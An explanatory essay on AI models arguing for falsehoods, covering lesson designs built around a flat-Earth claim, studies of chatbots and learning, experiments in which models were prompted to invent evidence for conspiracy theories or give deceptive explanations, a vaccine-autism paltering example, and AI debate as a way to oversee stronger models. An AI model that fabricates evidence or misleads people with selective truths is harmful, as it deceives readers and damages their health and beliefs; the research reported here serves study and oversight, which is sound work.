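The work pupils do depends heavily on how their school uses an assistant to argue for a false claim. Suppose a science teacher wants fourteen-year-olds to understand how people know that the Earth is round, and builds a lesson on the claim that it is flat. She could let each pupil ask an assistant for an essay defending the claim and hand it in. She could instead have the assistant play a flat-earther for the pupils to refute, or have it write a flawed page for them to critique.

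### Remembering what you produce

Psychologists have found that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it, which they call the generation effect. In a typical experiment, some people read the word "alcohol" and others see "ALC-H-L" and fill in the gaps. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. In an experiment from *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, people recognised 85 percent of the words they had generated, while a group that had only read the words recognised 76 percent.

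Those averages probably overstate what a pupil loses by not writing her own essay. The effect is larger for simple tasks like filling in letters. It is also about half as large when different people do the reading and the generating, according to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*. Someone who does both may pay less attention to the words she only reads. But the advantage of generating grows with the delay before the test, and schools want pupils to remember things for a long time.

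The effect also helps students remember an argument whether or not it is sound. A student who thinks up six arguments for a flat Earth will probably remember them better than one who reads six, but that helps her only if she also remembers what is wrong with them. If the teacher can choose who writes what, she should have the assistant write the false case and the students write the reply.

### Better practice, worse tests

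*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on students and chatbots, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths. Some used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints without giving away the answer (KQED, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*), and a third group had no chatbot.

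Compared with having no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. On a later test without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used it as a crutch. The tutor's users mostly avoided this loss, but their lead in practice did not turn into a comparable lead on the test.

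Help from a chatbot does not always have this effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, some of whom got maths hints written by ChatGPT. Hints leave the student something to do, and the people who got them improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help.

Students outside experiments may not choose the hints. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Other things changed in schools over those ten years, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Turkish experiment, but it does suggest that the problem extends beyond one set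 of classrooms.

An essay, unlike a maths problem, has no single answer to copy. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the most publicised study of essays, divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools, in three sessions each. Electrodes on the scalp measured how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was linked. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

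In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They point out that weaker links between brain regions could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and they doubt that reciting a sentence shows much about learning. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better check, but did not report the answers. The search-engine group quoted as accurately as the people with no tools, so outside help did not impair everyone's memory.

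The generation effect would predict the trouble with quoting, since people remember sentences less well when they did not write them. A fourth session is more interesting for teachers. Eighteen of the participants switched, so that people who had written unaided now used ChatGPT and people who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues report better recall among those who had started unaided, which would support letting students use an assistant only after they have worked out their own ideas. But the groups were tiny, and participants had already seen the essay topics. According to Stanković and colleagues, the Kosmyna paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately.

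The evidence about essays is limited, and the better evidence about maths only suggests what to expect. A pupil who asks for a flat-Earth essay and hands it in has practised only writing a request. She may learn something if she reads the essay closely, but the task doesn't require her to. The essay may also contain an argument she cannot answer, and no one will show her how to answer it.

Some developers have tried to stop the chatbot from doing the writing. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, which asks students questions about their reasoning and then helps them revise their own argumentative essays, without supplying any text. Its developers randomly assigned 65 secondary-school students to MAIKE or to a general educational chatbot with the same interface and underlying model. This is a good comparison because a difference between the groups would come from how the chatbot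 behaves. MAIKE would be harder to use for an essay arguing that the Earth is flat, since a chatbot that kept asking a pupil for better reasons would be helping her persuade herself of something false.

### A chatbot to argue with

In the second version of the lesson, the assistant defends the flat Earth and the pupil has to answer it. Researchers have built several similar chatbots. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which users reflected more on their own views when the chatbot tried to persuade them, but reinforced their own counterarguments when it was combative and seemed intent on winning.

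An AI can also oppose a student from within her own team. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (2026) describes an AI teammate for students preparing a debate, a setting closer to a debate squad's meeting than to a tournament round. The team has to support the student's answer to the question, but the developers give the AI the opposite view and tell it to push back so that she can anticipate the other team's arguments. It has to criticise her ideas, not her character. The instructions also define too much conflict as continuing to argue after the pair have covered most of the issues and the argument is good enough.

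Other systems play devil's advocate in groups, including the group decision-making system in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025). Song et al. report that such systems have given minority opinions more weight and made people feel safer speaking. *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025) cites the program ArgueTutor as effective at improving the argumentation skills of people working alone.

These results are encouraging, but Song et al. observe that researchers have mostly looked at what happens during the conversation. The Turkish students also did very well during practice. Researchers would need to test whether students who had argued with a chatbot could later handle a new argument without one.

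To see what a good opponent could add, suppose a pupil arguing that the Earth is round opens with a measurement Eratosthenes made in the third century BC. At noon on midsummer's day, the Sun was directly overhead at Syene, now Aswan in southern Egypt. In Alexandria, about 800 km to the north, it was 7.2 degrees from overhead. If the Sun is so distant that its rays arrive parallel, the difference must come from the curve of the Earth. Since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, the distance around the Earth is 50 × 800, or about 40,000 km.

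The chatbot replies that a flat Earth with a nearby Sun would give the same two angles. The Sun would only have to be 800 km ÷ tan 7.2°, or about 6,300 km, above Syene. This is correct, and many pupils who have learned about Eratosthenes from a textbook will never have noticed that the two angles alone don't rule out a flat Earth.

The pupil needs a third place to answer this. Murmansk, in northern Russia, is about 5,000 km due north of Aswan. If the Earth is round and 40,000 km in circumference, the midsummer noon Sun should be 45 degrees from overhead in Murmansk, because 5,000 km is an eighth of that distance. If the Earth is flat and the Sun is 6,300 km above it, the angle should be only about 38 degrees. A vertical metre stick there actually casts a shadow of about 100 cm, which matches the round Earth. On the flat Earth, the shadow would be about 79 cm.

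The pupil learned why two cities are not enough because someone defended a false claim competently. An assistant's essay might have included the same point about a nearby Sun, but she would not have had to find a reply to it.

If the pupil never thinks of a third city, she may leave thinking the flat-earther had a point. The teacher should have the assistant drop the role at the end and explain anything the pupil could not answer. The teacher should also forbid it to invent measurements, as debate rules do, or the pupil could lose the argument to a made-up number. If the assistant is too combative, the pupil may hold her view more stubbornly. That matters less here than in a discussion of the carbon tax, because she is right about the Earth, but she might keep that belief for a bad reason.

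### Falsehoods that come with an answer

In the third version, pupils critique a flawed text, and some of the evidence for it comes from science teaching. A refutation text states a common misconception and explains why it is wrong. For instance, it might mention the idea that a departing ship disappears only because it becomes too small to see, then explain that even through a telescope the hull vanishes before the mast. An ordinary textbook passage would give only the correct explanation.

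*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that readers learned more, on average, from texts that state a mistake and correct it than from texts that don't mention it. This answers one worry about the flat-Earth lesson, that merely mentioning a falsehood will make students believe it, at least when the correction follows immediately.

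Refutation texts do not always help, and their benefit can fade. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students learned no more from refutation texts than from standard ones. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, an experiment with working teachers, refutation texts corrected misconceptions about education at first, but the effect was gone within a month. The teachers were also no less inclined to use methods based on those misconceptions. Adding information that discredited the source of the mistake did not help either, which suggests that a science teacher would gain little by discrediting flat-earthers in front of her class.

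Refutation texts also give readers the answer, whereas the teacher wants her pupils to work it out. The generation effect is some reason to expect pupils to remember a refutation better if they produce it themselves, provided they get it right.

### Playing the villain

Another group of researchers has people handle falsehoods more actively. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played, the player runs a disinformation account and tries to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards six tricks, including impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and using emotional language. Its designers compare this to vaccination because they expect a weak dose of misinformation to prepare players to resist the misinformation they meet elsewhere.

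In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people play either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. The *Bad News* players became better at spotting misinformation techniques in 18 fake headlines. Their improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations larger than the other group's, a substantial effect for a short game.

However, a player might reject more fake headlines either because she has learned to tell true from false or because she has become more suspicious of everything. The table shows an imaginary player who judges 20 true headlines and 20 false ones. Believing a true headline is a hit, and believing a false one is a false alarm.

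| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Right answers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| Afterwards, if she is only more suspicious | 12 | 4 | 28 |
| Afterwards, if she is better at telling them apart | 16 | 4 | 32 |

A researcher who looked only at false headlines would see the same improvement in both cases, from 8 mistakes to 4. But the suspicious player has also stopped believing four true headlines, so her total score is unchanged. Her suspicion would lower her score outside the experiment, because most news that people see is true. With 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, her score would fall from 78 to 62.

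Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raised this objection in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), which reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about the pandemic, *Go Viral!*. Players became 0.41 standard deviations more suspicious than people who played Tetris or nothing, but only 0.08 better at telling true from false, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that the added suspicion could do more harm than good. Someone who wrongly rejects the evidence for Covid vaccines may be worse off than someone who wrongly believes that phone masts cause the disease.

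Two later experiments fit their account. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of psychology students repeat Basol and colleagues' experiment with more true tweets. Among the 353 participants, those who played the game lowered their belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) followed up an Indian study in which players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones. That study used different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the two sets of headlines for half of their 150 Indian participants, the improvement disappeared. However, their experiment had no comparison group and only two true headlines in each test.

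The game's supporters have since responded with much more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using a method that separates the two kinds of change. It found that games and short videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. After reading it, the psychologist Tom Stafford moved towards the supporters' view in *Helping people spot misinformation*, but he noted that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are too obviously fake, adding more experiments with the same flaw does not remove it.

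So it is still unclear whether *Bad News* teaches people to tell true claims from false ones. Even if it does, that would not show that writing a persuasive falsehood from scratch has the same effect, because players mostly pick from options the game offers.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why the game might fail. Players spend little time on what true news looks like, and some of the warning signs they learn, such as polarised language, also appear in reputable newspapers. Players might also learn more by judging many examples and finding out each time whether they were right. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added such exercises to the game in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 people, players who did the exercises improved by just 0.06 standard deviations at telling true from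 false, and those who only played did not improve.

### A page with mistakes in it

The teacher can avoid the main fault critics find in the game by including true statements on the flawed page. She might ask the assistant for a one-page case for a flat Earth with ten points, five sound and five faulty, and an answer key, which she checks herself. The pupils mark each point as sound or faulty and explain every fault.

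One sound point, which flat-earthers often make, could be that the horizon looks almost flat from an airliner. It would be faulty to conclude from this that the Earth is flat, because the curve of so large a globe is barely visible from ten kilometres up. Another point could be invented, such as a claim that the Earth's shadow had a straight edge during a lunar eclipse.

The hardest fault to catch in an argument is an omission. In 1838 Samuel Rowbotham looked along a straight canal in eastern England and reported that he could still see a boat six miles away, which he took as proof that the water was flat. An assistant's page arguing that the Earth is flat could describe this accurately and stop there. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace set up markers at equal heights along the same canal, and the middle one appeared higher than the ends, as it should on a curved surface. Air near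 the water can bend light enough to bring a distant boat into view, so Rowbotham's observation did not prove the water was flat. A pupil cannot discover the omission by rereading the page. She has to look up what happened next, as a debater would before a round.

When a page mixes sound points with faulty ones, a pupil cannot do well by distrusting everything. If five of the ten points are sound and she marks all ten as faulty, she gets only five right, the same score as a classmate who accepts all ten.

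A pupil could also learn the names of fallacies without learning why the arguments fail. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a chatbot that teaches people about bad arguments by asking them questions. Its feedback form includes a question about how often the chatbot named a fallacy without explaining it. The teacher should check her pupils' answers for the same problem. A pupil who says "That's cherry-picking" should get no credit until she says what Rowbotham's supporters left out.

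None of these researchers compared the three versions of the lesson, so the case for the second and third rests on separate findings about hints, refutations and feedback. A school could compare them by randomly assigning classes to the versions and testing everyone a month later, without a chatbot, on a new page of sound and faulty claims. The delay matters because the teachers' gains from refutation texts had disappeared by then. The new page should cover something other than the shape of the Earth, since hardly any of the pupils will ever need to persuade someone that it isn't flat.

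## Experiments on readers of arguments for falsehoods

The teacher would tell the pupils in those lessons that the assistant was defending a false claim, but nobody tells third-party readers who come across an assistant's essay online. Researchers have run large experiments on people in a similar position, who did not know that the AI arguing for something false had an assigned side. In most of the experiments the AI argued in conversation, so people could reply, unlike readers of an essay.

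### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

The fullest evidence comes from four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false.

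The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, they prompted the model to build the strongest case it could, sound like a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form said that some information might be inaccurate. They learned only afterwards that the AI might have been trying to mislead them.

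One participant started out 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent.

The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100. An automated fact-checker rated the model's factual claims in support of the theory, and the last column gives the share it rated false.

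| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

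GPT-4o raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, unless it had to stick to accurate claims. Three newer models had larger effects in both directions, though they also wrote about twice as much. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when prompted to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

In the first experiment, large changes in belief, which the averages don't show, were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 percent of them, but in only 7 percent of those who heard arguments for their theory. The misleading model tended to make people slightly more inclined to believe, while the honest one persuaded a smaller number to give up the theory almost completely.

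Of the three new models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and moved people furthest towards the conspiracy theory. This is only a hint that lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive, because the models differ in many other ways.

### A correction a few minutes later

Everyone whom the model had tried to talk into a theory then read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99 percent on the aircraft theory ended at 10 percent.

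So people can recover from an argument for a falsehood, and may even end up better informed than before. But this correction was nearly ideal, because the experimenters gave it within minutes and addressed exactly the claims each participant had heard. Someone who reads an essay online may never see a correction, and one written for the general public may not mention the point that persuaded her. Costello and colleagues also measured everything in one session, so they can't say whether the false belief or the correction would have lasted a week.

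### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the prompt no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was almost as good as before at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them.

The drop had two causes. In about 15 percent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't. It often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was less convincing. The averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points there, compared with about 12 when the model was free to lie. Slightly more than half of the drop therefore came from weaker arguments, and the remainder from the conversations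 where the model didn't argue for the theory.

An increase of 8 points is still a lot for a case built mainly from true statements. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. An assistant could tell a worried parent that autism diagnoses have risen in recent decades, and that parents often first notice the signs around the age when children get their first measles vaccine. Both statements are true, but the parent would be misled because the assistant left out the large studies that found no link between the vaccine and autism. Debate rules on evidence wouldn't prevent this either.

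The researchers recruited people separately for the second and third experiments instead of randomly assigning them, and the average age was 59 in one group and 48 in the other. Arguments against the theories worked about as well on both groups, so even if the younger group was harder to persuade, that seems unlikely to explain much of the difference in results.

### Whether truth has an advantage

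People have hoped since at least Mill that true claims will do better than false ones in open argument. The GPT-4o results suggest that this advantage is small or absent when the arguer can lie. But Costello and colleagues chose participants who were unsure, and who may have known too little to notice the flaws in the false case.

Truth is easier to test with a quiz, because every question has a right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone. Others could chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. A third group chatted with a human who earned money for persuading them. The researchers told the quiz takers that their partner might be a person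 or an AI and might not be helpful, but not which answer it was arguing for.

Quiz takers picked the answer Claude steered them toward 89 percent of the time when that answer was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because most people would have got most of the questions right anyway. Those who worked alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Truthful advice from Claude raised this to 82.4 percent, and deceptive advice lowered it to 55.1 percent. Deceptive advice therefore seems to have had the larger effect, about 15 points compared with 12.

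That comparison is also unfair, because Claude had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Without any advice, about 30 out of 100 answers would have been wrong and 70 right. On balance, Claude fixed 12 of the 30 wrong answers (about 41 percent) and spoiled 15 of the 70 right ones (about 22 percent). By this measure, arguing for the truth worked nearly twice as well as arguing for falsehoods. In a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, the figures work out at 34 and 23 percent. The human persuaders had smaller effects than Claude in both directions.

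Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this problem by looking at conversations in which the model argued against the participant's answer. Their questions were mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic. They told participants that their "advisor" might not always be correct, but not that it had an assigned answer. Across 677 conversations with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, the model persuaded participants 81 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong one.

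Almost all of that gap came from people who were confident in their first answers. The estimated advantage of truth was about 1 point for someone who was 50 percent confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90 percent confident. Among people who were right at first, 60 percent of the confident ones were misled, compared with 82 percent of the hesitant ones. Among people who were wrong at first, confidence made little difference to how easily they accepted the truth.

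This fits the conspiracy experiments, where everyone was unsure and truth had little or no advantage on average. It also suggests that the vaccine essay is most likely to mislead a parent who has only a vague impression that vaccines are safe. Confidence alone doesn't help. The questions were tricky, and 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Some falsehoods are also harder to defend than others. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations, because anyone who works through the doubling can see that day five is wrong. The vaccine claim is easier to defend because a reader can't refute it by reasoning alone. The evidence against it is in medical records that she hasn't seen.

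### People are worse at defending what they know is false

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues also assigned people an answer to persuade others of. They succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. Their success rate was lowest, at 26 percent, when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. GPT-5 succeeded 63 percent of the time with false answers.

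Perhaps people are uncomfortable arguing for something they know is untrue, or can't think of good reasons for it. The people arguing were ordinary volunteers, and trained debaters would probably do better. Still, an assistant can now argue well for a claim that an ordinary person knows is false and wants to spread, but would often have defended badly on her own.

People are also slow to notice that an AI keeps misleading them. In another of these experiments, participants had four conversations with a model that was either right every time or wrong every time. Among participants who weren't told the correct answers, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 89 percent in the fifth conversation, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 percent. Among those who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. The quiz takers in the study by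 Liu and colleagues slowly became warier, following Claude's wrong advice about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question.

### An explanation that nobody can question

In all these conversations, people could ask the AI what it meant or tell it that it was wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), participants could only read what the AI wrote, which is closer to reading an essay. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

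An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the size of the effects. A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and adding one or two sentences of bad reasons raised it by another 0.32. On true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

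Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. But a reader who already leans towards the right answer has little reason to change her rating when an honest explanation agrees with her. A deceptive explanation disagrees with her, so it can shift her rating further. Similarly, Claude had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

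Participants who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with an explanation. Readers were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, wouldn't support it. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation described a publicity bus tour, but such a tour wouldn't show that anyone had announced the event.

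The experiment has weaknesses. GPT-3 is now very old, and current models would presumably write fewer explanations with such obvious gaps. The earlier version also tested trivia questions, and at least one of them seems to have its answers reversed. It labels the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders really are bright orange. The published version reports results only for the headlines.

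### More facts, and more false ones

Another set of experiments tested what makes an AI persuasive and how that affects its accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models about political issues, mostly contested positions like the carbon tax rather than settled falsehoods. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

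But the same instruction made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. A later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an earlier one and made more false claims.

The data don't support the conclusion that the models persuaded people by lying. Conversations with the same number of claims were about equally persuasive however many of the claims were false. Llama 3.1 405B also became no more persuasive when it was told to use made-up information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The false claims may have appeared because models trying to produce as many facts as possible ran out of true ones.

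These results seem to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o became much less persuasive when it had to be accurate. The choice of topics may explain the difference. Made-up facts add little to the case against a carbon tax because plenty of true facts support it, but few true facts support the vaccine claim. If so, a rule against false claims would barely affect essays on contested positions but would seriously weaken essays arguing for settled falsehoods.

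The amount of information also seems to explain why current models beat good human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who tried to persuade people by text message on policy questions. The debaters helped choose the questions and spent about eight paid hours on research. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching.

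A model would have less of this advantage in an essay, because a human writer can take a week to write one and can make it as long as she likes.

### From the laboratory to an essay online

Essays probably persuade people less than conversations do. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included people who only read a 200-word message from the AI. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. The message moved people by about 7 points, and the conversation by 10 or a little more. Being able to answer back did not protect people from the AI, because it gave the AI a chance to deal with their objections. An essay can't reply to its reader in this way, but 7 points is still a large effect for 200 words.

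The researchers also paid these people to take part, whereas someone scrolling through social media can skip an essay after the first line. Participants did show some interest, since they stayed for about seven exchanges when they needed only two to be paid. But they had already agreed to spend time on a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people's attention may be the main obstacle to mass persuasion by AI.

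Only the 2025 political experiments included a follow-up. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change it had produced. The other experiments on false claims measured beliefs or answers immediately, so it is unclear whether a new belief in a falsehood lasts as long as a new opinion on policy. It might fade faster, because the person is likely to come across the truth.

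Most of the results also rely on what people said they believed, and some participants may have moved the slider because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The quiz is better evidence because people lost money when they accepted Claude's wrong answers. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After participants heard arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After they heard arguments for it, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with any of the models, an increase that could be due to chance.

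People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately start to believe. That would slow the spread of a false essay, but it would do less to protect a child whose mother reads the vaccine essay, tells nobody, and cancels the appointment. None of these experiments tracked what participants did afterward.

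## Whether an opponent, a caveat or a correction protects readers

A debate judge who hears a team argue that vaccines cause autism will hear the other team's answer a few minutes later. Someone who reads the same argument in an assistant's essay may see a disclaimer at the top that it does not express the assistant's view, or no warning at all. Some researchers have tested how much an opponent helps, and others have tested labels, warnings and corrections, but mostly on different texts and topics.

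### One advocate or two

Much of the evidence on opponents comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know how a person could check the work of an AI that knows more than she does. One proposal is to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while she judges. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. The reader of an essay is too, except that she can't ask questions.

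Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers. The AI advocates could read and quote from the whole story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Sessions lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit whether there were one or two advocates.

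| Judges | No help | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% right | 54% | 76% |

The AI judges were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent they would have scored by believing everything a lone advocate said. Human judges scored much higher, but they were paid annotators who had passed a screening test, and ordinary readers may be less careful.

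Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two advocates but less accurate when they heard only one. If the same holds for human readers, one-sided essays will mislead more people as models get better at writing them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. When only the advocates could see a relevant text, judges usually did better with a debate than alone, although they did better still when they could read the text themselves. On questions in subjects such as maths and logic, where the advocates had no hidden text, a debate gave judges little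 or no advantage over answering alone.

Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is so often wrong. Some of the apparent benefit of an opponent therefore reflects the harm done by a lone advocate. An opponent could protect a reader from a misleading essay and still leave her no better informed than if she had never read it.

### Newer results, including failures

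Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about Covid-19 instead of stories. Half of their 68 human judges held mainstream views on the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a session with one advocate.

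The second average combines large shifts in both directions. Judges who started out right were still right only 49 percent of the time after the lone advocate argued for a false answer, while judges who started out wrong ended up right 75 percent of the time after it argued for the true one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned one advocate. This is weaker support for debate than the title suggests. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, and because the debate group began below 50 percent, random guessing would also have raised its accuracy.

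AI judges in the same study did not reliably benefit from reading debates. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another criticise the solution, with a weaker model as judge. The critic was free to agree with the solution. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successes, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the objections instead of just noting that there were some. This explanation is plausible, but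 five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues also found no clear difference from extra rounds. This is encouraging for written essays, because one good reply printed underneath might give readers most of the protection that a live opponent does. Readers still have to be able to check the reply. A programmer can run the code that a critic says will fail, but a parent reading two conflicting accounts of a vaccine study may have no way to tell which is accurate.

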